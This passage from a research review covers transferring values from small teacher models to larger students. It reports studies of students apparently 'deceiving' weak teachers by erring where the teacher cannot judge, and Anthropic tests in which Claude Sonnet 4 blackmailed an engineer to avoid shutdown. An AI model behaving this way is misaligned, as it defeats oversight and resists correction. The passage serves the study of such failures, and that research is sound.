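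A small teacher's parameters do not fit a larger student, so a developer would have to add the noise to the student's own pretrained parameters. This might weaken the student's old habits, but it would also damage skills that the small teacher could not fully restore. Even when Lee and colleagues used the method on a 2-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size, the student's score on a test of general knowledge fell by almost 5%.

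## Do the values hold where the teacher cannot judge?

Suppose a small teacher model never lies to customers about refunds, and a larger student learns the same habit. The student later writes a mathematical proof with a gap that few readers would notice. An honest model would point out the gap. The teacher cannot guide the student in this case, because it cannot follow the proof well enough to recognise that the proof is misleading.

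The teacher's examples fit several rules. "Never mislead people", "never lie about money" and "never write anything the teacher would recognise as false" all forbid the lie about the refund, but only the first forbids the misleading proof. A student could therefore match its teacher on every case the teacher understands and still behave differently elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic raise the same problem when discussing "model spec midtraining", an extra stage in which the model trains on explanations of the intended values before it sees examples. They hypothesise that examples alone don't fully specify the intended lesson, especially when it is a complex principle.

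### Training with two conflicting goals

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*. Their teacher models judged which of two replies was less harmful, and larger students learned from those judgements. The smallest teacher was the smallest GPT-2 model, and the students included Mistral-7B.

The researchers trained each teacher on 4,000 correctly labelled pairs of replies, had it label another 4,000 for the student, and kept 4,000 for testing. They trained students under three conditions:

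- **No conflict.** The student learned only from the teacher's labels.
- **Explicit conflict.** Whenever the student favoured the more harmful reply, training also pushed it further in that direction.
- **Implicit conflict.** The student also learned from 4,000 human judgements about which reply was more helpful. The two goals can clash, as when someone asks for help with a crime.

The implicit conflict is closest to ordinary practice, since a developer who distilled a small model's caution into a larger student would probably also train the student to be helpful.

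A second goal is likely to make the student worse at judging harm, so the researchers looked at where the new mistakes fell. They counted a pair as "known" to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model gave the less harmful reply a probability of at least 75%. Mistakes on pairs that only the student knows are the most worrying, because the student has the ability to judge them and the teacher cannot notice the error. The researchers defined

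deception score = new mistakes on pairs that only the student knows ÷ all new mistakes

where a new mistake is a pair that the student judges correctly without the conflict and wrongly with it. If the conflict causes 200 new mistakes and 60 are on pairs that only the student knows, the score is 0.3.

When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, the scores were all about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest teacher. The score was higher for more capable students of the same teacher, but lower when the same student learned from a better teacher. The pattern was similar when students saw only the teacher's choices, and in a small test of honesty about unanswerable questions. Each result comes from a single training run.

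Keeping only the pairs that the teacher had judged correctly and confidently did not solve the problem. Having the teacher train a medium-sized model, which then taught Mistral-7B, lowered the score, but much of the problem remained.

### Deception or ordinary failure?

A student could produce much the same results without deceiving its teacher, that is, without working out what the teacher cannot judge and misbehaving there for that reason. Yang and colleagues lean towards deception as the explanation, though, and suggest that more capable students are more prone to it.

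The researchers treat any score above zero as evidence of deception, but random mistakes would also produce a positive score. If the teacher doesn't know 30% of the pairs the student originally judged correctly, and the student's new mistakes are spread randomly across all the pairs it originally judged correctly, the score will be about 0.3. A more capable student knows more pairs that its teacher doesn't, so its score should rise even if its mistakes are random. When Yang and colleagues checked this with the largest GPT-2 model as the teacher, the score grew faster than the share of pairs that only the student knew, particularly under explicit conflict, so random mistakes probably don't explain the whole increase.

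Weak guidance could explain the rest. On pairs the teacher cannot judge, its labels are often uncertain or wrong, so the student may learn only a slight preference for the better reply. Even a weak competing goal can then reverse that preference.

One of the researchers' examples fits this explanation. A user asks how to steal electricity, and the models compare a reply listing methods with one suggesting legal ways to get affordable energy. The table shows the probability each model gave to the harmless reply.

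| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Teacher (GPT-2) | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B trained on correct labels | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B trained on the teacher's labels | 0.53 |
| The same, with helpfulness training | 0.30 |

The student was close to undecided before the conflict was introduced. These probabilities come from differences in score, and the drop from 0.53 to 0.30 corresponds to a change of about 0.97 in that difference. The same change would lower a student's probability of choosing the harmless reply from 0.90 to 0.77, so it would still choose correctly.

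This could also explain why confident, correct labels did not help. They gave the student no guidance on the remaining pairs, so they did little to protect its judgement there against the helpfulness training.

Yang and colleagues also tested for deception when there was no conflicting goal, by comparing students of weak teachers with models trained on correct labels. The stronger students again made more mistakes on pairs that only they knew. The researchers acknowledge that this may simply reflect where the teachers' wrong labels fell.

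A better test would compare pairs on which the student was equally confident before the conflict, some known to the teacher and some not. If the student still gave way more often on the unknown pairs, a weak initial preference could not fully explain this. Even then, the student might be responding to another difference between the pairs, such as difficulty.

Ordinary failure is still a problem for developers. Later training could weaken the values distilled from a small teacher, most of all in cases the teacher cannot check, and a test based on the teacher's judgements would miss the damage.

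### Confident mistakes when the teacher is unsure

In the later paper *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a Llama student with 8 billion parameters was confidently wrong and its Llama teacher, with 3 billion, was unsure. They kept the word "deception" for these cases but said that their measure does not prove strategic intent.

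They trained each model either by fine-tuning on preferred replies or by reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of the student's mistakes where the student gave the better reply a probability below 25% and the teacher gave that reply a probability between 25% and 75%. The last two columns show results on separate datasets about harmful replies.

| Teacher's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
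|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

Training the student with reinforcement learning increased the share every time. For students trained this way, the better teacher differed between the two datasets, so neither way of training the teacher was consistently safer.

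Osooli and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that a developer could measure. They had the teacher label the same prompts three times and calculated how much the student's confidence in the teacher's choices varied. Settings with more variation tended to have more confident mistakes where the teacher was unsure (rank correlation 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting). However, they compared only eight settings and did not test whether reducing the variation would prevent mistakes.

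A more serious limitation is that the students were wrong on 47 to 56% of the test pairs, about as often as guessing would be. The researchers measured preference by comparing the average probability a model gave to the tokens in each reply, which probably reflects how predictable the wording is as well as which reply the model favours. The experiment therefore cannot show that students learned a value and then lost it where their teacher was unsure.

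The paper's mathematics gives a clearer picture of the risk. It proves that

student's error ≤ (√teacher's error + √misfit)²

where misfit has the same meaning as in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the teacher was 5 units from the truth, the student moved 4 units away from the teacher, and the student's squared error came to 9. Without the theorem's assumptions, it could have been as high as (5 + 4)² = 81, because the student might have moved directly away from the truth.

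### Reward models on unfamiliar data

If a student fails on unfamiliar cases, a better teacher might not have helped. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the failure comes from the teacher. They trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others about the same broad value, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion.

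The datasets differ in several ways. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. People compared the replies in both, whereas UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. A reward model could learn what one group of raters liked without learning a general idea of helpfulness.

The table shows how often Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 chose the preferred reply, in percent. ANCHOR is the researchers' method for improving performance on unfamiliar data.

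| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large model trained on correct labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

The ordinary student outperformed its teacher on all three datasets but was only slightly better than chance on Anthropic's. Its success on familiar data was therefore weak evidence of how well it had learned to recognise helpfulness elsewhere.

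Le and colleagues then compared students with large models trained on correct labels from the dataset used for testing. Averaged over all the transfers to unfamiliar datasets, the ordinary student was 6.37 percentage points less accurate. This gap has two parts:

6.37 = 5.22 (remains with correct labels from the original dataset) + 1.15 (added by the teacher's labels)

About four-fifths of the gap would have remained even if the student had learned from correct labels instead of a small teacher. A better teacher would therefore have closed only a small part of the gap in these tests. The result also supports the view that students can fail beyond their training data without deceiving anyone.

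#### Keeping the student's representations

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset distorts what the student learned in pretraining. A pretrained model may already represent many features of a good reply, such as whether it answers the question. If the preferred replies in the training data are usually longer, fine-tuning might strengthen the features related to length and weaken more useful ones.

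Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training. Both versions process the same reply, and training penalises differences between their internal activity:

loss = loss against the teacher's labels + λ · average squared difference in internal activity

The comparison covers the tokens of the reply at the model's final layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The student can still learn which features should count in favour of a reply, but changing the features themselves increases the penalty. After training, the developer discards the frozen copy.

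ANCHOR reduced the extra gap caused by the teacher's labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. The confidence loss, which gives more weight to the student's own predictions, reduced it only to 1.05. ANCHOR could do little to reduce the other 5.22 points, so the total gap was still 5.45.

The best anchoring strength, λ, was 0.0001, the smallest value the researchers tried. Larger values made it harder for the student to learn the task. ANCHOR also failed in some cases. For example, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, below its teacher's 59.4%. Correct labels would have raised the score only to 58.4%, which suggests that the two datasets reward different things.

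Elasticity could make a student lose its teacher's values by pulling it back towards its pretraining, but staying close to pretraining helped here. The difference may be that ANCHOR preserves the features a student uses to make judgements but leaves it free to learn new judgements from them. Le and colleagues studied broadly shared preferences for helpful and harmless replies, so they did not test whether anchoring would also help a student extend a value specific to its small teacher.

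### Giving reasons as well as examples

Explaining why an action is right can also reduce the number of rules that fit the examples. Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goals by acting unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It acted unethically 22% of the time on average.

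The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas that closely resembled the test, but misconduct fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to consider ethical questions carefully, and removed the instruction before training. The AI still behaved well in every example, but it now tended to explain its reasons. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

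A third kind of data, much less like the test, consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the dilemmas with reasons. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader audit, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass one test.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

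Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller class of model, the improvements from documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training was meant to make the model less harmful, so it supported the same values and was an easier test than Yang and colleagues' conflicting goals.

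Evidence on how far such training generalizes is mixed. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning for beneficial traits improved behaviour in subjects and tasks outside the training data, even when the training covered only one subject. But Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

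Neither *Teaching Claude Why* nor Lindsey's remark covers a smaller teacher. With a written constitution as a guide, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice used to train Claude Sonnet 4. A smaller model might answer the refund question correctly but give a poor reason, such as the risk of a fine for the company. A student that learned this reason might see nothing wrong with the misleading proof.

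## What happens after several steps up a model family?

A developer who managed to pass a trusted model's values to a larger one would probably want to do the same with the next model. Researchers call this bootstrapping. The developer aligns a small model, uses it to train a somewhat larger one, uses that model to train a larger one still, and so on. Burns and colleagues trace the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others. Researchers hope that a teacher only slightly weaker than its student can still judge most of what the student does.

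Christiano's proposals add help for the overseer before each distillation step. A person might think for much longer than the AI did, or consult the current AI about what its successor is doing. OpenAI has described a version in which a person who cannot defend a whole computer network splits the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The AI first learns tasks small enough for people to demonstrate, then larger tasks built from them. The teachers in Burns and colleagues' bootstrapping experiments had no such help, so the experiments tested only whether several short steps work better than one long one.

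### Short steps in chess

Burns and colleagues used a chain of four model sizes, with each model labelling the training data for the next. Chess was a promising case because the performance gap recovered (PGR) had been much higher when teacher and student were close in size.

Suppose a small model solves 20% of chess puzzles, and three larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if they trained on correct moves. If the largest model learns directly from the smallest and closes 5% of the gap between 20% and 80%, it solves 23%. If each model learns from the one before it and closes 40% of the gap between its teacher's score and the score it would reach with correct moves, the three larger models solve 28%, 41% and 56%.

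The real experiment showed the same pattern. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. In preliminary tests, however, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none for reward models. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a wider gap between teacher and student lowered PGR only in chess. On the other tasks PGR stayed about the same or rose, so one long step was less of a disadvantage.

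This explanation may be incomplete. If the largest model in the invented example also closed 40% of the gap in a single step, it would solve 44% of the puzzles, still fewer than the 56% it solves with short steps. Short steps should therefore help somewhat even when PGR doesn't depend on the gap. One possible reason they did not help reward models is that a student's labels are less useful than equally accurate labels from a model trained on correct answers, because the student's remaining mistakes are the easiest to learn. But PGR for reward models was already low, so the expected gain was small and a preliminary test could have missed it.

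A high PGR means that the student didn't keep the teacher's mistakes, so the chess result doesn't show that three steps would preserve a value better than one. Some evidence suggests that a smaller gap helps with preferences. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements in alignment when teacher and student were closer in size, and Yang and colleagues found that an intermediate model improved the final student's accuracy. But smaller gaps also mean more steps, and the value could be lost at any of them.

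### Small teachers in commercial development

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA used a form of bootstrapping to build its 340-billion-parameter model. The first teacher was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model from Mistral. NVIDIA used data generated by Mixtral to post-train an early version of the large model, which then outperformed Mixtral. This new model generated better data for training a later version. NVIDIA concluded that a student's performance is not limited to that of its teacher.

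Only the first round had a smaller teacher. NVIDIA also defines a "weak" model by its test scores, regardless of its size.

Models generated over 98% of the post-training data, but people still had a strong influence. They annotated about 20,000 examples, half of which recorded their judgements of replies. NVIDIA used those judgements to train a reward model, which it then used to discard poor conversations and, in later rounds, to rank competing replies. The final model's values could have come from these people as well as from Mixtral, and its benchmark scores can't be used to separate the two influences.

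*Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a later family that includes a 56-billion-parameter model. Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion parameters, generated synthetic web text for pretraining. Nemotron-4 340B generated dialogues and helped expand a collection of mathematical text from 14 billion tokens to over 100 billion. Mixtral had helped to train Nemotron-4 340B, whose text was then used to train another generation. A model family can therefore have several teachers at once, some smaller than the student and some larger.

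### How small losses add up

If a developer maintains one line of models that descends from the trusted teacher and a control line that descends from an ordinary one, the effect of several steps is

final difference = original difference × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where r₁ is the retention at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. If a frank teacher and an ordinary one differ by 40 percentage points, five steps with constant retention would give these results:

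| Retention at each step | Share left after five steps | Final difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 13 points |
| 0.9 | 59% | 24 points |
| 1.1 | 161% | 64 points |

To keep 80% of the original difference after five steps, a developer would need to retain about 96% of the remaining difference at each step. Few experiments are precise enough to establish that. If a test can show only that each step retains between 80% and 100%, the share left after five steps could be anywhere from about a third to all of the original difference.

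The highest average retention in Tang and Yen's repeated runs with science answers was 0.74. At that rate, 22% would remain after five steps. But their teachers were larger than their students, so a chain in which each student is larger than its teacher might retain more or less.

Multiplying retention across steps follows from the definition of retention, but retention could easily change from step to step. Amplification, for example, must eventually stop, because if the control line stays at 25% frankness, retention of 1.1 at each step would take the other line past 100% after seven steps.

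### A preference that lasted ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Every model started as a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, so the students were no larger than their teachers. The researchers trained the first teacher on 90 answers that named the owl, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. This student then generated the number lists used to train the next student.

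Across three such chains, the first teachers mentioned owls in every answer about choosing an animal. Their students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation did in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

Retention rose from 0.56 at the first step to an average of 0.86 per step between the first and fifth generations, and 0.93 between the fifth and tenth. If it had stayed at 0.56, only about 0.3% of the tenth generation's answers would have mentioned owls. The first teacher had learned from text about owls, while every later teacher had learned from numbers. Whatever the first student learned had already passed through number lists, which may be why later students lost less of it.

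Chance also affected what carried over. Eight teachers trained the same way from different random seeds all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers chose two of the three chains because a large share had passed, so the results may be better than a typical teacher would produce. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, few examples passed, and the preference did not carry over.

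A preference can also remain in a model's internal activity when its answers don't show it. The students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that a chat model receives before a conversation. When the researchers removed the prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but its internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the first teachers'. Adding the students' shift to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers, even without the prompt. A developer who tested a late generation in only one setting could wrongly conclude that a trait was gone.

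### How a weak tendency can grow

Cognitive scientists study similar chains in people, which they call iterated learning. Each person learns from the previous person's examples, then produces examples for the next. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, cite an experiment in which people had to learn how one quantity depended on another. Whatever relationship the first person had seen, people's shared expectations had replaced it with a straight, rising line by the fourth learner.

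*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo et al., 2024) applies this idea to language models. It treats a model's existing tendencies as a prior, which is the probability the model assigns to each possible rule before seeing any examples. Each model updates its prior on its predecessor's examples, picks the rule that now has the highest probability, and writes new examples from it. If all the models share the same prior and nobody filters the examples, the chain eventually settles on a rule that the prior favours.

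A simplified calculation shows how a slight tendency can win. Suppose every student starts with a 3-to-2 lean towards flattery and combines it with what it learns from its teacher:

student's odds of flattery = 1.5 × teacher's odds of flattery

A trusted teacher is frank 80% of the time, so its odds of flattery are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The control teacher is frank half the time. The table shows how often their descendants are frank.

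| Steps | Trusted teacher's line | Control line | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| 1 | 73% | 40% | 33 |
| 2 | 64% | 31% | 33 |
| 3 | 54% | 23% | 31 |
| 4 | 44% | 16% | 28 |
| 5 | 35% | 12% | 23 |

Only the original teacher contributes frankness, while each student adds its own tendency to flatter, so the chain drifts towards flattery. Retention over all five steps is still about 0.76 because the control line has drifted too. A developer who looked only at retention might therefore be satisfied with a model that now flatters people about two-thirds of the time. Retention also varies between steps, although every student learns in the same way. It is about 1.1 at the first step, so a test of that step alone would suggest amplification.

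#### Evidence from language models

Ren and colleagues saw a weak tendency toward common words grow when a language model repeatedly invented acronyms. The model started with 20 examples in its prompt, wrote 20 more, and then used its latest acronyms as examples for the next round. It learned only from these examples, and its parameters did not change. When 4 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, the share of common words eventually rose to 93.5%. Passing on only uncommon acronyms held that share to 25%.

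The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B over several rounds on its own replies, using another model to pick the most and least helpful ones. The replies kept getting longer. Telling the judging model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth, and the replies stayed helpful. But a much stronger preference for short answers made them less helpful.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not strictly fit a larger student learning from a smaller teacher, because the two start with different knowledge. They suggest that the theory may still partly hold if the models trained on similar text, which is common within a model family. A tendency that all the models learned in pretraining could then return a little at each step.

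Guo and colleagues tested longer chains by training LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations. Each generation started from the same base model and trained on passages written by the previous one. The researchers scored how systematically the form of a sentence matched its meaning. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the chain began with artificially regular text, the score started at 0.52 and still ended at 0.33.

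A separate model judged the passages by whether they were coherent and whether a reader could recover their content. Keeping the best 70% prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not. The experiment concerned language structure, but it suggests that a developer who wants a value to last should select examples for that value at every step, rather than just use less of the teacher's text.

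### When traits hold, fade or grow

Iterated learning does not always strengthen a trait. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, cynicism about people and superstitious optimism. They then trained a series of models of the same size, each starting from the original model and trained on its predecessor's answers. The traits mostly held steady or faded.

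More data helped traits last. With enough examples, a mystical, emotional tone survived at least 20 rounds without getting stronger. This fits Ren and colleagues' theory, in which the student's own tendencies matter less as the number of examples grows.

Traits rarely grew, and their growth was fragile. When the models trained on documents instead of conversations, a trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of 270 runs. In one conversation experiment, starting with 24 examples of superstitious optimism made the trait grow, but starting with 26 made it nearly disappear by the sixth round. Writing usually got worse when a trait grew, and one model ended up producing mostly emojis.

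Preference training was the exception. Each model started from its predecessor's parameters and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Because each round pushed the model further from the original, traits often grew over many rounds, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each round removed nearly all of this growth.

Each new, larger model starts from its own pretraining, so a step up a model family resembles a restart. This may make a trait more likely to fade than to grow without limit. But if the developer reuses the same rewards or preference data, they can push each new model in the same direction.

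#### The effect of fresh human data

Developers can also add human writing at each step. Researchers mainly recommend this as protection against model collapse, in which models that train on other models' text gradually lose accuracy and variety. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the mixture as

training data = (1 − λ) · human data + λ · text from the latest model

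where λ is the share of model-written text. Enough human data in every round can keep errors from building up. *Break Step* (2026) makes the same point and finds that a particularly fast loss of vocabulary comes from reusing the same random draws in every generation. Changing the draws each time prevented it.

Human data could also dilute a teacher's values. Training the trusted line and the control line on the same human text makes them more alike. In the simplest case, where a student adopts the average of its training data and λ is 0.5, retention is 0.5 at each step, so about 3% of the original difference would remain after five steps. This would be harmless if the human text expressed the desired value, since both lines would move towards it. If the text favoured something else, the developer would have to teach the value again or use a method that transfers only the change that alignment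 made to the smaller model.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unwanted habit that grew over several generations of commercial models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The words usually appeared in harmless metaphors, and OpenAI was not especially worried at first. The increase became much more obvious with GPT-5.4.

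Much of it came from "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other ChatGPT responses did.

OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The company found this tendency in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that personality.

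The habit then also spread through reused training data. The reward made creature words more common in the answers that the model wrote during training. Some of those answers became examples for later fine-tuning, which made the model more likely to use the words again. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit.

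OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

This is good evidence that a habit can outlast the feature that encouraged it, but weaker evidence about distillation from smaller teachers. OpenAI does not give the models' sizes, so the later models may not have been larger. Rewards and copied answers also acted together, and there was no control line of models trained without the copied answers. The rise in GPT-5.5 therefore does not show how much the habit would have grown through copying alone.

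Mentioning goblins is also a verbal habit, and such habits may spread more easily than values. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) describes a similar increase in hedges, connecting words and dashes when models train repeatedly on their own text. A value such as frankness has to affect what a model says in many different situations, so counting particular words would not measure it. Flattery might still spread much as the goblins did. Roe and colleagues consider it a natural candidate because users may keep rewarding agreeable answers, and it would be much harder to notice than mentions of goblins.

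## How can a value be passed on without the teacher's weaknesses?

A large model that learns to imitate a small one can pick up the small model's mistakes along with its values. Several recent methods try to separate the values from the mistakes by comparing the small model with an earlier version of itself. If a developer has trained a small model to be frank, the difference between its predictions before and after that training should contain the frankness but not the weaknesses that both versions share. The developer then passes only this difference on to the large model. The confidence loss limits the small model's influence but does not separate its values from its mistakes.

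The teachers in this section are smaller than their students unless the text says otherwise.

### Adding the small model's change to the large model

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, combined three models each time they chose a token:

new score = large model's score + (small model's score after training − small model's score before training)

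A score here is the logarithm of a probability, so adding and subtracting scores means multiplying and dividing probabilities. The results are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the only possible answers are a frank one and a flattering one.

| Answer | Small model before → after | Ratio | Large model | Large model × ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
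| Frank | 20% → 60% | 3 | 30% | 0.90 | 72% |
| Flattering | 80% → 40% | 0.5 | 70% | 0.35 | 28% |

The large model's frankness rises by 42 points without any training. The small model's rose by 40, so retention is about 1.05, with the unaltered large model as the control. If the large model had started at 5%, the same ratios would have raised it only to 24%, a retention of about 0.5. A strong tendency against frankness in the large model can therefore still limit the effect.

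Mistakes shared by both versions of the small model cancel out. If each gives Sydney a 70% chance of being the capital of Australia, the ratio is 1 and the large model's answer doesn't change. But values can cancel too. If the small model was already gentle with bereaved people before its frankness training, the difference between the versions won't include that gentleness. To pass it on, the developer needs to have kept an earlier version that lacks it.

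Mitchell and colleagues tested the formula on three model families. In one test, they added the change from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to a 70-billion-parameter base model. On a scale where the small fine-tuned model is 0 and the large fine-tuned model is 1, the combinations averaged nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy, while helpfulness improved less.

They also trained one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed the changes from the two training runs in different proportions. The mixtures gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, as rated by GPT-4, when applied to the 70-billion-parameter model than they did at the smaller size. This suggests that a developer can choose a balance between two values using small models and apply it to a much larger one.

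### Training the large model to make the same change

The formula requires three models to run together whenever the large one writes. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, instead trained the large model to make the change itself. For each reply, apart from an adjustment for length, they minimised

loss = (γ · large model's change − small model's change)²

where a model's change is the logarithm of the reply's probability after training minus the logarithm before. If γ is 1, the large model should change as much as the small one did. If γ is 0.1, it should change ten times as much.

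In one of their experiments, they rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for keeping its summaries within an arbitrary, narrow range of lengths, then transferred the change to a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model learned the preference about as well as one trained directly on the reward. This is good evidence that a simple preference can pass from a smaller model to a larger one, although a length limit is much simpler than a value such as honesty.

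The researchers also tested general helpfulness by having a judge compare the models' answers with a reference model's. Preference training raised the small model's win rate from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring the change from that training to the large model raised its win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, whereas training the large model directly on the same preference data gave a rate of 39.3%. Zhu and colleagues call this amplification and say they cannot explain it. Some of it may come from the choice of γ, which they set to 0.1 in a separate dialogue experiment.

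### Contrastive weak-to-strong generalization

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses the small model's change to write better training text. The method has four steps:

1. **Align the small model.** It writes five answers to each request, a reward model picks the best and worst, and the small model learns to prefer the best.
2. **Write new answers with both versions.** At each position, discard any token that the aligned version considers less than a tenth as probable as its favourite. From the rest, choose the token with the highest value of log(probability after alignment) − (1 − α) · log(probability before).
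3. **Fine-tune the large model on these answers.**
4. **Train the large model to prefer them.** It answers the same requests itself, then learns to favour the small models' answers over its own.

When α is 1, the aligned small model generates the text alone. Lowering α gives more weight to tokens that alignment made more likely. The researchers used 0.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama.

The table shows average win rates, in percent, on two tests of general helpfulness.

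| Large model's training | Qwen 3B → 7B | Llama 3B → 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Answers from the small model before alignment | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Answers from the small model after alignment | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive answers (steps 1 to 3) | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Full method | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Ordinary distillation from the aligned model seems to have achieved almost nothing, but the student of the unaligned model provides a control. Alignment raised the small Qwen model's own score from 22.8 to 37.8, so retention was

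(35.9 − 23.4) ÷ (37.8 − 22.8) ≈ 0.83

The student kept most of the benefit of alignment, but learning from the small model's answers also lowered its score by about 12 points, so it ended up roughly where it started. The contrastive method kept the benefit without that drop.

The method also works between model families because the large model receives only text. The Qwen student reached 51.7 with a Llama teacher, and the Llama student reached 42.8 with a Qwen teacher.

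However, the small models got their preferences from the reward model in the first step, which had 8 billion parameters, about as many as the students. The paper acknowledges that students can still inherit biases from the small models.

### Scoring the student's own writing

Two methods from July 2026 apply the small model's change to text that the large model writes. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, call theirs Direct-OPD. Ordinary on-policy distillation compares the teacher's probability for each token with the student's, as in the earlier example of "Post about it online". Direct-OPD compares the teacher with its own earlier version instead:

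score = log(teacher's probability after training ÷ teacher's probability before)

If training lowered the teacher's probability for "Post" from 4% to 1%, the score is about −1.4. The score is zero if the probability was 1% both before and after training, regardless of the probability the student assigns to the word. A further penalty keeps the student close to its original behaviour.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, describe W2S-OPD, which builds a temporary teacher from the same three models as the formula at the start of this section:

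temporary teacher's scores = large model's scores + α · (small model's scores after − before)

The student writes its own text and learns to match the temporary teacher's probabilities. A small α has little effect, while a large α makes the teacher too different from the student.

Both studies transferred what small models had learned from reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows each student's accuracy in percent, measured on one competition for the first student and averaged over four competitions for the second.

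| Student | Small teacher | Student before | Ordinary on-policy distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B (Direct-OPD) | 51.3 | 56.7 | about 50 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (W2S-OPD) | 48.8 | 17.0 | 46.5 | 51.8 |

The first student was already better than its teacher. It got worse when it imitated the teacher but improved when it learned how the teacher had changed. The second student started out much worse than its teacher and ended up better.

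#### Where the signal becomes unreliable

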